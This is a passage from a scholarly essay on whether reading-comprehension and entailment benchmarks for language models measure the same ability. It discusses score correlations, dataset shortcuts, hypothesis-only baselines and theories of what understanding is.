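Correlations in this table depend heavily on which models are included. Across all five, LogiQA 2.0 and HELP correlate at 0.88, about the same as Belebele and XNLI. Without Falcon, a much weaker model, the correlation drops to 0.24. The two entailment datasets still correlate at 0.96 among the remaining four, but that figure depends on GPT-4, which has the lowest score of the four on both. Among the three reasoning models the correlation is 0.21, so the 0.96 is weak evidence that entailment is a separate ability.

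Five models are too few to conclude much from any of these numbers, but Falcon's effect on them is an example of a general pattern. Correlations between almost any two tests will be high in a group that ranges from very weak to very strong models and low in a group of similar models. A correlation between comprehension and entailment is therefore informative only when compared with their correlations with other tests in the same group of models.

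Scores can also differ widely within one kind of test. GPT-4 scored 72.25% on LogiQA 2.0 but 58.49% on LogiQA22, which has the same format and comes from a later year of the same examination. Liu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models are sensitive to small changes in the data. GPT-4 may also have seen some of the older questions in training.

### Near the top of the scale

The models in that table are well behind the best of late 2026. Newer pairs of scores are hard to find because developers, who usually published both in the years of BERT and RoBERTa, have largely stopped reporting entailment. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found only one major large language model, GPT-3, that was released with an entailment score.

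They tested whether the neglect was justified, using five entailment datasets and six models from the Llama and Mistral families. The models did poorly without solved examples and much better when a few were placed before each item. With the examples, larger models did clearly better than smaller ones on nearly every dataset. The best scores were between 80% and 90% on some datasets, but no model exceeded 70% on ANLI.

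This seems to contradict Vania and colleagues, who had found three years earlier that SNLI and MultiNLI could hardly separate strong models any more. The results probably differ because Vania and colleagues first trained each model on the dataset, using hundreds of thousands of pairs for MultiNLI, whereas Madaan and colleagues gave their models only a handful. A dataset can be too easy for models trained on it and still be useful for comparing models that weren't.

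Correlations between tests stop being informative when scores approach the top, even if the tests measure the same capacity. In item response theory, the curve relating ability to the chance of success, p, has a slope of p(1 − p) for an item with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. The slope is 0.25 at a 50% chance of success and about 0.05 at 95%, so the same small improvement in ability raises that chance only about a fifth as much. A strong model is on this flat part of the curve for nearly all the items in an easy test.

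Differences between models then shrink until chance outweighs them. Imagine two tests of 500 items that measure one capacity perfectly, apart from the luck of which items they happen to contain. For a model that is right 90% of the time, luck typically moves the score by 1.3 points. The correlation to expect between the tests is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models:

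r = (real spread)² / ((real spread)² + (luck)²)

If the models' scores typically differ from their average by 10 points, the correlation will be at least 0.95, even though luck affects middling scores more. If the scores are all close to 90% and typically differ from their average by 1.5 points, it will be about 0.56. A researcher who found 0.56 might conclude that comprehension and entailment are only loosely related, although the two tests in this example measure the same thing.

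Doubtful labels also make it harder to compare how models rank on the two tests. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama model had labelled incorrectly, and found some room for interpretation in every one. For one pair, 31 of 100 people had chosen the same label as the model, and for another, a majority had chosen the model's label over the official one. Once a model gets nearly all the clear cases right, the rest of its score depends on how often it happens to match the official labels on unclear ones. A comprehension test has different unclear cases, so different models may score highest on it for reasons that have little to do with reading.

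### Children who take several reading tests

Even for people, different tests of reading comprehension can give conflicting results. Keenan, Betjemann and Olson (2008), in *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess*, gave 510 children aged 8 to 18 five common measures of reading comprehension. The correlations between the measures ranged from 0.31 to 0.70. Two of the measures used the same passages, which the children first retold and then answered questions about, yet the two scores correlated at only 0.41. Measurement error lowers such correlations, but probably not by enough to explain the disagreement. If each measure correlated at 0.8 with a repetition of itself, the corrected correlation would still be only about 0.51 (0.41/0.8).

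The researchers also tested how well the children understood speech and how well they could decode, that is, turn printed words into spoken ones. A factor analysis of all the scores gave one factor for comprehension and one for decoding.

| Measure | What the child does | Comprehension | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRI questions | Answers questions about a long passage | 0.79 | −0.06 |
| GORT | Answers multiple-choice questions about a shorter passage | 0.69 | 0.04 |
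| QRI retelling | Retells a long passage | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Woodcock–Johnson | Supplies a missing word in a short text | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| PIAT | Picks the picture that matches a sentence | 0.37 | 0.58 |

The last two measures, which correlate at 0.70, depend more on decoding than on comprehension. One uses gap-filling and the other uses pictures, but both have short texts, often a single sentence. A child who misreads one word in such a text may have no other context to rely on, whereas in a passage of several hundred words the rest of the story can make up for the error. Text length therefore explains the pattern at least as well as question format does. MultiNLI and RACE differ in length in a similar way, since MultiNLI has one-sentence premises and RACE has long passages.

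These differences affect individual children. Keenan and colleagues cite a study in which 43.5% of the children had a comprehension deficit according to at least one of three tests, but only 9.4% did according to all three. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they have the same label. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* compares a comprehension test with only non-fiction passages to one that also has stories and single sentences, and argues that the two may call for different skills.

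Other results give more support to the idea of a single capacity. *The Dimensions of Reading Comprehension in Dutch Children* reports that a few early studies found only one dimension in reading comprehension, although numerous later ones found that tests differ in the skills they require. In *Differential lexical predictors of reading comprehension in fourth graders*, four comprehension measures correlated with one another at between 0.64 and 0.73 among 292 children, well above most of the figures from Keenan and colleagues. But one of the vocabulary tests correlated with the same four measures almost as strongly, at between 0.58 and 0.65. The evidence for convergent validity is therefore good, but there is only weak evidence that the comprehension tests measure something distinct from word knowledge (discriminant validity).

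None of these studies compares comprehension questions with entailment items, although some reading exams for people contain both. In some items on IELTS, an international test of English, the candidate reads a passage and marks statements about it as "true", "false" or "not given". These are entailment items in which the passage is the premise and the three answers correspond to entailed, contradicted and neutral.

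The exam adds the marks for these statements to those for its multiple-choice and gap-filling questions and reports one reading score. This treats judging statements and answering questions as parts of one capacity, which is the examiners' decision rather than a finding. Candidates' answers to the individual items could test whether they are. Both formats would share the same passages, language and candidates, and the candidates' listening scores could serve as the control that the comparison between Belebele and XNLI lacks.

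## Can either test be passed without reading the text?

A high score is evidence of reading only if a model needs the text to get it. To check this, researchers hide the premise or the passage, train or test a model on what remains, and compare its accuracy with that of guessing or always giving the most common answer. Without the sentence about Mara, nobody should be able to tell whether her train left at 8:10 or 8:40. If a model still does well on such items, it is using something else, often a shortcut, which is a regularity in the dataset that allows correct answers without the intended reading.

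### Hypotheses that give away their labels

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI without the premises. The classifier, which uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly and 52% to 54% of MultiNLI's. Always giving the most common label scores about 35%.

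The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses seem to have developed habits. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. For entailed hypotheses, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral ones, they added a purpose or an adjective, which made these hypotheses longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their example of an entailed hypothesis for a caption about two dogs was *There are animals outdoors*, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

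Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that were given the premises. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. This gap suggests that the model relied heavily on the shortcuts, but it must have used the premises too, because with the classifier's cues alone it would have got nearly all of the second group wrong. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tests this reliance more directly by giving RoBERTa premises that contain no useful information. RoBERTa's accuracy still differed by 23.3 points between hypotheses with known cues and those without, and it was below chance on the hypotheses without them.

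Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network on ten datasets using only the hypotheses. On six of them it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label, with the largest gain on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%). On DPR, a set of pronoun problems recast as entailment, it scored 50%, the same as guessing. But DPR's hypotheses repeat nearly the whole premise, as in *People raise dogs because dogs are obedient*, so a reader could label many of them from general knowledge without seeing the premise. The best model with access to the premises was also at chance. A chance score with the premise hidden therefore shows only that this particular model couldn't predict the labels from the hypotheses.

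### Questions that need no passage

*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) paired comprehension questions with random passages. One of the datasets, CBT, gives 20 sentences from a children's book and removes a word from the next sentence. For missing verbs, one model was right 55.7% of the time without the story and 52.5% with it, presumably because the rest of the sentence usually narrows down the verb enough.

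Kaushik and Lipton also hid the question and kept the passage. On Who did What, where the reader has to supply a person's name, a model still scored 52.2%, compared with 67.0% when it had both the question and the passage. They suspect the model had memorised facts about particular people.

Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, hid the passages of three multiple-choice datasets, including RACE++, an extended version of RACE. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones. The models differ from row to row, so results are best compared within a row.

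| Dataset | Format | Guessing or commonest label (%) | Premise or passage hidden (%) | Shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | 34.3 | 67.0 | 86.5 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 35.4 | 53.9 | 77.0 |
| RACE++ | Multiple choice | 25.0 | 57.3 | 85.0 |
| Cosmos QA | Multiple choice | 25.0 | 68.5 | 84.5 |
| ReClor | Multiple choice | 25.0 | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| CBT (names) | Gap-filling with ten options | 10.0 | 50.6 | 74.9 |
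| SQuAD | Span extraction | – | 4.0 (F1) | 79.1 (F1) |

The problem is about equally serious for entailment and multiple-choice tests. SQuAD is the exception, which Kaushik and Lipton attribute to its format, because a model can hardly mark the right words in a passage without reading it.

Multiple-choice questions often have wrong options that a reader can reject at once. One RACE++ question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Liusie and colleagues measure how far a model can narrow the choice without the passage by calculating the effective number of options:

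N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each option. If it gives 25% to each of the four options, H is 2 and N is 4. If it gives 50% to each of two options and 0% to the others, H is 1 and N is 2, so the question in effect has only two options.

People can use the same clues. Without the passages, three graduate students correctly answered 92% of the 100 questions on which the model was most certain, but only 32% of the 100 on which it was least certain.

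Professional exams have the same weakness. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports that a model scored 49% to 51% at all four difficulty levels with the passage hidden. At C1, one of the advanced levels, showing it the passage raised its score by only 5.5 points, to 56.9%. Comparing that score with the 25% expected from guessing would therefore overstate how well the model understood the passage.

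### A sentence that shares the question's words

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the text in place and added a distracting sentence to it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A program changes key words in a SQuAD question, so that *When did Mara's train leave?* might become *When did Tom's bus leave?*
2. It picks a false answer of the right type, such as "7:15".
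3. It combines the two into a statement, *Tom's bus left at 7:15*.
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that would change the right answer. The sentence then goes at the end of the passage.

The average F1 score of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the researchers used whichever approved sentence lowered a model's score most. With one approved sentence chosen at random, the models' average was about 47, while people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

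The added sentence answers a different question. A model that answers "7:15" is in effect treating *Tom's bus left at 7:15* as support for *Mara's train left at 7:15*, so its comprehension error is also an entailment error. It probably makes this error because it treats shared words as a sign of support. The same habit helps on SNLI, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

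### Newer models

All of these models are now obsolete, but newer language models can still answer some items correctly when part of the item is missing. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-5, the answer options to general-knowledge questions without the questions. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 chose correctly on 55.7% of the items in ARC, a set of school science questions.

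Some of this success was shallow. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wasn't given the question, picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly.

More often, the models' written reasoning recalled facts, rejected false options or tried to reconstruct the question. When a model reconstructed an ARC question, its version matched the original 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% if it answered wrongly. Working out a question from its options takes considerable skill, so Balepur and colleagues argue that success without the question isn't always a flaw. This is convincing for a test of knowledge, but less so for a reading test, because inferring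 what a passage probably said is different from finding out what it says.

In entailment, newer models respond to a subtler cue, which is how common the verbs are. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that in entailed pairs the hypothesis tends to have a more common verb than the premise. This is because a specific statement entails a more general one, and general verbs are usually more common. For example, *Mara whispered to Tom* entails *Mara talked to Tom*, and "talk" is more common than "whisper". The pattern has exceptions, so the researchers tested models separately on pairs that follow it and pairs that reverse it. The score is again the chance of ranking an entailed pair above one that isn't, so guessing gives 50.

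| Model | Pairs that follow the pattern | Pairs that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-8B after entailment training | 85.2 | 62.5 |

Training raised the smaller model's score by 11.2 points on items where the shortcut works and by 0.8 points on items where it doesn't. The shortcut works on most items in an ordinary test, so the gain there would look like a large improvement in judging entailment.

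Larger models seem less easily misled by superficial resemblance. In *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026), smaller models often failed when the premise looked like the hypothesis but did not entail it. Most of the larger models gave the right label on items with the particle *shika* ("only").

### Entailment items written by language models

Language models can now write test items much more cheaply than crowdworkers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions SNLI's crowdworkers had received and a third of SNLI's training captions. When they trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, it correctly labelled between 86% and 96% of the model-written items, compared with 72% of SNLI's.

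The models were more repetitive than people. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict captions about some other activity. The word "swimming" occurs in about a third of its contradictions, so a classifier can label all of these from that word alone.

Bad labels did not cause the shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 items from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. Checking labels one at a time can't reveal a pattern that appears only across thousands of items. The three models date from 2023, and newer ones may write more varied hypotheses, but anyone using them to build a test would have to check.

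### False agreement and false disagreement

Shortcuts can make scores on the two tests agree even if no model reads the text. Suppose a four-option comprehension test and a three-label entailment test each have 100 items, 60 of which contain a cue. Three models ignore the text and differ only in how many cues they have learned to use. They guess on all the other items.

| Model | Cues it uses in each test | Comprehension score (%) | Entailment score (%) |
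|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 47 |
| B | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 73 |

The correlation between the two scores is 1. A researcher could easily take this as strong evidence of a shared reading ability.

Cues that don't depend on reading the text can also make a model's scores on the two tests differ when its understanding is the same. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly in both formats by understanding the text. On the other 20 comprehension questions, it gets 16 right because the wrong options are weak. On the other 20 entailment items, it gets only 4 right because a word like "no" suggests the wrong label. It then scores 96% on comprehension and 84% on entailment.

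### What conversion does to shortcuts

Converting comprehension questions into entailment items removes some shortcuts. Demszky and colleagues looked for SNLI's cues in the 2,000 hypotheses they made from MovieQA. Negation words no longer marked the non-entailed hypotheses, general words no longer marked the entailed ones, and length had little or no relation to the label. This makes sense because each question produced one hypothesis from a right answer and one from a wrong answer. Any word in the question appears equally often with both labels, so only the answers can contain cues to the label.

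The answers may still do so. The analysis covers word counts and sentence lengths, not how well a classifier would do on the hypotheses alone. If a reader can reject a wrong option without the passage, they can also reject the hypothesis made from it without the premise, as with *Mina's sister's name is David*. Since models can answer more than half of RACE++ without the passages, hypotheses made from its options probably contain many such clues.

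Shortcuts that depend on comparing options should mostly disappear if a model judges each statement separately. A model that sees only *A car engine could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction* can't tell that the other options were all kitchen items. It could therefore do worse on the converted items only because it has lost a shortcut.

Conversion can also create new cues. In the 2020 survey, Poliak warns of this using a dataset of paraphrases recast as entailment. Its makers created non-entailed hypotheses by replacing a word with one that people had judged a bad paraphrase, which produced ungrammatical sentences like *That is the way the system creations*. A model can label these by checking the grammar. Converted comprehension questions would have the same problem if the conversion program garbled wrong answers more often than right ones.

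SciTail's hypotheses contain a weaker cue to the label, even though they all come from correct answers. The network that Poliak and colleagues trained in 2018 labelled 66.6% of SciTail's items correctly without the premise, while always choosing the most common label would score 60.0%. The cue may exist because a search program finds supporting sentences more easily for some facts than for others.

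If an entailment item is turned into a comprehension question by offering the three labels as answer options, the hypothesis is unchanged, so its cues remain. Turning the hypothesis into a "who" or "when" question removes part of it, which may remove the cue.

### Items and passages seen in training

A model may also have seen the test during training, since developers train language models on web text that can include published datasets and their answers. Hiding the passage doesn't distinguish a model that remembers the answer from one that rejects weak options, because both can do well without it. A model that has memorised a question in its original wording may also answer it correctly but misjudge the sentence made by converting the question and answer into a statement, which would look like a difference between comprehension and entailment.

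Familiarity with a passage can help a model even if it has never seen the question. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, used Wikipedia's edit histories to find earlier and later versions of the passages in six comprehension datasets. They kept only versions that still contained the answer and grouped them by similarity to the text in each model's training data. They also excluded questions that the model could answer without the passage.

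On BoolQ, the accuracy of OLMo 2 7B fell from 71.1% on the most similar versions to 12.5% on the least similar, which is far below chance for yes-or-no questions. People's accuracy showed no consistent decline, so the edited passages were still readable. One possible explanation for the model's low score is that questions it could answer correctly without the passage were excluded. This left many questions that it would get wrong without the passage, and it may have given those same wrong answers when the passage looked unfamiliar.

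The decline was smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several pieces of text. The largest of the eight models had 13 billion parameters, and the method needs access to the training data, so it can't show whether the leading commercial models have the same weakness.

### Remedies and their limits

**Contrast sets** pair each item with a slightly altered version that has a different answer. For example, the passage about Mara could become *Mara caught the 8:10 train and didn't need the next one, at 8:40*. The answer to *When did her train leave?* changes from 8:40 to 8:10, and the hypothesis *Mara's train left at 8:40* changes from entailed to contradicted. A model that ignores the passage gives the same answer both times, so it cannot get both right. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) suggests altered passages of this kind for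 comprehension tests. However, someone has to write and check the alterations, and a model may still pass by using cues from the passage, such as the word "caught", without following the whole sentence.

Adversarial collection asks people to write items that an existing model gets wrong, often over several rounds. *HypoNLI* (2020) points out that this takes more time and money. Filtering out items that a model can solve with the text hidden is cheaper, but it can reverse a cue instead of removing it. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "no", and 80 of them are contradictions. If the filter removes those 80, "no" becomes a perfect sign that a hypothesis is *not* a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues therefore prefer to balance cues across the labels. They add that filtering can discard sound inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal".

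Filtering also requires deciding what counts as a shortcut. Sugawara and colleagues note that the same pattern can be a bias in one test and legitimate knowledge in another. Knowing that people usually board the next train after missing one is part of understanding Mara's story, but it also lets a reader guess the ending. They suggest using fictional or counterfactual situations, where general knowledge helps less.

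Another option is to change the training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to training items that a model can label from the hypothesis alone. With this correction, accuracy on SNLI fell by only 0.20 points. The standard test items contain the same cues as the training items, so this figure is weak evidence of whether the model now relies on them less.

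The simplest remedy is to publish the ordinary score alongside the score with the text hidden. A comparison of comprehension and entailment needs this baseline for both formats, from the same model and the same items. A weak model can miss cues that a stronger one would use, while a very strong model may do well by sound inference from the part of the item it can still see. Examining how the model reached its answers, as Balepur and colleagues did, helps to distinguish sound inference from reliance on cues.

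## What would success on both tests show about understanding?

If a model does well on both tests, and its scores fall to chance when researchers hide the premise or the passage, then it is getting its answers from the text. Whether it also understands the text depends on how understanding relates to inference, a question linguists were debating well before either test had large datasets.

### Inference as part of understanding

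*Using the Framework* (Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, 1996), which presents the small entailment test FraCaS, makes the boldest claim. It calls the ability to draw inferences "centrally constitutive" of semantic competence, the grasp of what sentences mean. On this view, drawing inferences from a sentence is part of understanding it, not just a sign of having understood it.

One of their reasons is that a representation of a sentence's meaning is useful only if something follows from it. A program could translate *Mara took the 8:40 train* into an internal code, but the code would be no better than the original words unless the program could use it to conclude, for example, that Mara travelled by rail.

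They also argue that readers need inference to work out what a sentence means. Ten words with two senses each can combine in 1,024 ways (2¹⁰), and Cooper and colleagues note that expressions of fewer than twenty words can have thousands of possible readings. People rarely notice, because they discard readings that are inconsistent or implausible. "Took the next one" could describe a theft, but someone who has just read that Mara missed a train will understand that she caught the 8:40.

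This second argument is harder to reject because it applies to all reading, tested or not. But it doesn't show that an entailment test measures the inferences involved. A reader can rule out the theft without putting that conclusion into words, and might still be poor at judging written hypotheses.

Cooper and colleagues also place the two kinds of test on a single scale. Items at one end have a sentence or two of text, all of it relevant, as in a logic textbook. Items at the other end are high-school exercises in which students answer questions about a longer text. The difference is one of degree, but it is important because the reader of a long text has to find the relevant premises and ignore the rest. This scale is a better argument for a shared capacity than convertibility is, because it shows that both tests require drawing conclusions and that long texts also require searching for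 premises. However, it covers only questions whose answers follow from the text by deduction, and Cooper and colleagues claim this for only some of the questions in school exercises.

The neutral label is a problem for any account based on deduction. A program that finds a proof of a hypothesis has shown that it follows, but a program that finds none may not have searched long enough. No procedure can always determine whether a proof exists, because first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is undecidable. Yet people see at once that countless statements do not follow from what they have read. Cooper and colleagues suspect that this ability matters as much as seeing what does follow.

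### Necessary, sufficient or constitutive

Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues made a weaker claim in *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding* (2003), that detecting entailment and contradiction is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. If one report states that a bombing killed no civilians and another that two civilians died in it, anyone who understands both can see that they conflict. A Stanford lecture (2014) also calls the capacity for such inferences necessary, "though probably not sufficient". Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch had wanted a stricter definition of entailment, but they agreed that a system can't be said to understand language if it can't handle textual inferences (quoted in Poliak).

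Condoravdi and colleagues think the ability that entailment tests measure is not enough for understanding, because understanding a text also means knowing what the world would have to be like for the text to be true. An entailment test directly measures only how well a reader can relate one text to another. It also requires the reader only to recognise consequences, so someone could confirm every consequence that others suggested and never think of one unprompted. Comprehension questions with free answers partly test whether readers can think of consequences themselves, but they don't test whether readers know what would make the text true.

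These claims have different implications for a model that passes one test and fails the other, assuming that both scores are accurate.

| Judging entailment is... | Passes comprehension, fails entailment | Passes entailment, fails comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| necessary for understanding | The model doesn't understand | Undecided |
| sufficient for understanding | Undecided | The model understands |
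| part of what understanding is | The model lacks that part | The model has that part but may lack others |

A model that passes both tests has met one requirement for understanding according to the necessary claim, and it understands according to the sufficient claim. According to the constitutive claim, it has at least the parts of understanding that the test items cover.

The constitutive claim fits uneven results best. QwQ-32B scored 92% on law-school questions and 62% on HELP, the entailment test about "every" and "some". If success on HELP were necessary for understanding, we would have to conclude that the model understands nothing, which seems much too strong. If HELP's labels are right, the model more plausibly has a poor grasp of how certain words affect what a sentence entails.

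Failing an entailment item is evidence against understanding only if the item requires no special knowledge. A reader who doesn't know that belladonna and deadly nightshade are the same plant, for example, won't see that an instruction to uproot one is an instruction to uproot the other. Condoravdi and colleagues attribute this to a gap in botanical knowledge, not in understanding language.

The riskiest claim is that success on the tests is sufficient to show understanding. For example, according to Quanta Magazine, language models had scored about 97% on one set of Winograd pronoun problems by 2021, roughly as well as people, but this did not settle whether the models understood language. Condoravdi and colleagues compare a bad test to judging a measles cure by whether the spots have gone, even though make-up could be hiding them.

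### What a reader of a story should know

Even if understanding consisted only of inference, a test would still have to include the right inferences. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that test-makers look for difficult questions instead of first deciding what a reader needs to know. They compare this to training as a sprinter by copying whichever gym exercises look hard.

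Their criticism applies to both tasks. The crowdworkers who wrote SNLI and MultiNLI could choose which inferences to test. People who write comprehension questions tend to leave out whatever seems obvious. For example, few would think to ask whether Mara left on the 8:10, but a program that got this wrong would have misunderstood the whole sentence.

Dunietz and colleagues start instead from psychological research on what people keep track of when they read stories. They divide it into four kinds of content, which the Mara sentence can illustrate:

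- **Spatial:** Mara is not on the 8:10 when it leaves.
- **Temporal:** The 8:10 leaves before Mara's train does.
- **Causal:** Mara travels on the 8:40 because she missed the 8:10.
- **Motivational:** She takes the next train, rather than going home, because she still wants to make the journey.

They take a "why" question to mean why one thing happened rather than another. In their example, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. A full explanation of why he didn't stay outside includes the facts that it is raining and that he would be dry indoors, and the general rule that most dogs dislike getting wet. An ordinary question about the story might test only one of these.

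For a pilot test, they wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE. The questions formed 98 groups, most of them pairs that asked for the same information in different words. They gave the questions to XLNet, a language model that had scored 81.75% on RACE, and to two colleagues without technical degrees.

| Questions | XLNet (%) | Guessing (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
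| Spatial and temporal | 33 | 20 | 93 |
| Causal and motivational | 38 | 13 | 97 |
| All | 37 | 15 | 96 |
| All, counted only if every wording is answered correctly | 20 | 4 | 93 |

XLNet covered 27% of the distance from guessing to human performance on single questions, and 18% on groups. It was also inconsistent, getting both wordings right only 20% of the time. That is closer to the roughly 14% (0.37²) expected if its success on one wording were unrelated to its success on the other than to the 37% expected if it were perfectly consistent.

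The pilot doesn't show how much of the drop from 82% to 37% comes from the new content, because its questions also had more options than RACE's. The researchers also designed the wrong options to be tempting, for example by reusing words from the passage. They could have written equally tempting options for RACE's original questions for comparison. Two stories are also a small sample, and XLNet is long obsolete, so its scores aren't evidence about current models.

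The argument about content doesn't depend on those scores, because a test that never covers motives can't show whether a model understands them. Adding entailment items to comprehension questions solves this only if the new items cover what the questions left out. Either format could cover it, since *Mara left on the 8:10* can be used as a hypothesis or turned into a question. Dunietz and colleagues regard their four kinds of content as a minimum. They leave out a story's message, for example.

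### Levels of reading

Sugawara and colleagues look for gaps differently, using the construction–integration model, a psychological account of reading that distinguishes three levels. The surface structure is the words and grammar. The textbase is the set of claims in the text, with links between neighbouring claims. The situation model is a coherent picture of what the text describes, which also draws on the reader's background knowledge and often on images or sounds.

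Both tasks can have items at every level.

| Level | Comprehension question | Entailment hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Surface structure | *Who missed the 8:10?* | *Mara missed a train* |
| Textbase | *Which train did Mara take?* | *Mara travelled on the 8:40* |
| Situation model | *What would Mara probably have done if she had arrived earlier?* | *Mara would probably have taken the 8:10 if she had arrived earlier* |

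The second row requires the reader to connect "the next one" with 8:40. The third requires imagining a morning that the sentence doesn't describe.

Typical items from the best-known datasets are at the lower two levels. Sugawara and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of SQuAD questions require only one sentence of the passage, and Demszky and colleagues found the same for nearly all the MultiNLI items they examined. An item that requires several sentences may still be below the top level. Sugawara and colleagues assign questions that combine several facts to the textbase, because a reader can often link the facts without forming a picture of the whole.

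SNLI is a partial exception, because a reader has to imagine a scene, though a very small one, to see that a woman talking on the phone next to a dog is not asleep. RACE has more demanding questions, such as those about a passage's theme or its author's purpose, which Sugawara and colleagues assign to the situation model. These are also among the questions that convert worst into entailment. In a pair of standard tests, much of the highest level of understanding is therefore tested only by the comprehension test.

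The levels describe what an item requires, not how a model must process it. Sugawara and colleagues want test-makers to show that a correct answer depends on the intended steps, for example by asking who escaped, and from where, before asking where she went. They don't argue that programs should read as people do.

### From a score to a claim

Drawing a conclusion about understanding from a test score requires several assumptions. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) sets them out as six steps, adapted from educational testing, and uses SQuAD as its example. The last column of the table covers what an entailment score would add.

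| Step | What has to be true | Evidence from SQuAD | What an entailment score adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain definition | The items call for the relevant knowledge and skills | Its makers sorted 100 questions by type of reasoning, but the types omit time and cause | Nothing, unless its items cover other content |
| Evaluation | The scoring captures how well the model did | Word overlap measures only one aspect of performance | A second method of scoring |
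| Generalization | The score would be similar under other conditions | Systems do much worse on news and product reviews | Evidence from other texts and another format |
| Explanation | The intended ability produced the score | Distracting sentences mislead the systems | A little, if the two datasets have different shortcuts |
| Extrapolation | The model does well on related tasks | Success should carry over to Natural Questions | Direct evidence |
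| Utilization | The results are useful and don't encourage harmful systems | Its makers did not address social biases | Nothing |

A second test adds the most support to the generalization and extrapolation steps. These steps are worth checking because GLM4-9B answered 48% of its exam questions correctly as multiple choice but only 12% correctly in all four formats. Matched items give the best evidence of generalization across formats, while separate datasets give better evidence of extrapolation.

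How much passing a second test adds also depends on why models without understanding pass. Suppose half of all models understand what they read and always pass both tests, while a third of the others pass each test. A model that passes one test then has a 75% chance of understanding. Passing the second raises that chance to 90% if, among models without understanding, passing one test is unrelated to passing the other. If the same third passes both tests, perhaps by relying on shared words, the chance stays at 75%.

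These calculations assume that everyone agrees on what understanding is. Sugawara and Tsugita doubt that a test can supply a definition. They propose that a model understands language under certain conditions if and only if its test performance makes an average observer confident enough that it does. Test users decide what they need from the test, so a company that searches product manuals and a court that compares witness statements could reasonably set different standards.

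The advice to specify the conditions is sound, but the "if and only if" has an odd consequence. Suppose observers are confident in a model until someone discovers that it used a shortcut. By this formula, the model understood until the discovery and then stopped, without changing. It would be more natural to conclude that the observers had been wrong. Sugawara and Tsugita describe their proposal as an account of how we know whether a system understands, not of what understanding is, and it works better read that way.

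### Form and meaning

Some researchers hold that no score on either test could show that a model trained only on text understands it. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as the words themselves, has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate, and training text contains the forms but not the intentions.

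They illustrate this with a thought experiment, which Sugawara and Tsugita summarise. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one person. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to reply convincingly until the other person needs help with something new, such as a bear attack. They expect it to fail then because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

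Sugawara and Tsugita reply that this failure isn't certain, since a system that had read enough could have learned useful advice about bears. Failure wouldn't prove a lack of understanding, because people fail such tests too. In one contest based on Turing's imitation game, judges took a person for a machine because the person wrote long, well-informed paragraphs. Sugawara and Tsugita also question whether understanding requires much contact with the things that words refer to. Most people have only a vague idea of what counts as "bacteria" but use the word competently.

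They also reply that training text is not mere form, because the people who wrote it meant something. This is true, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller, who can accept that the writers meant something and still deny that a system could recover their meaning from the words alone.

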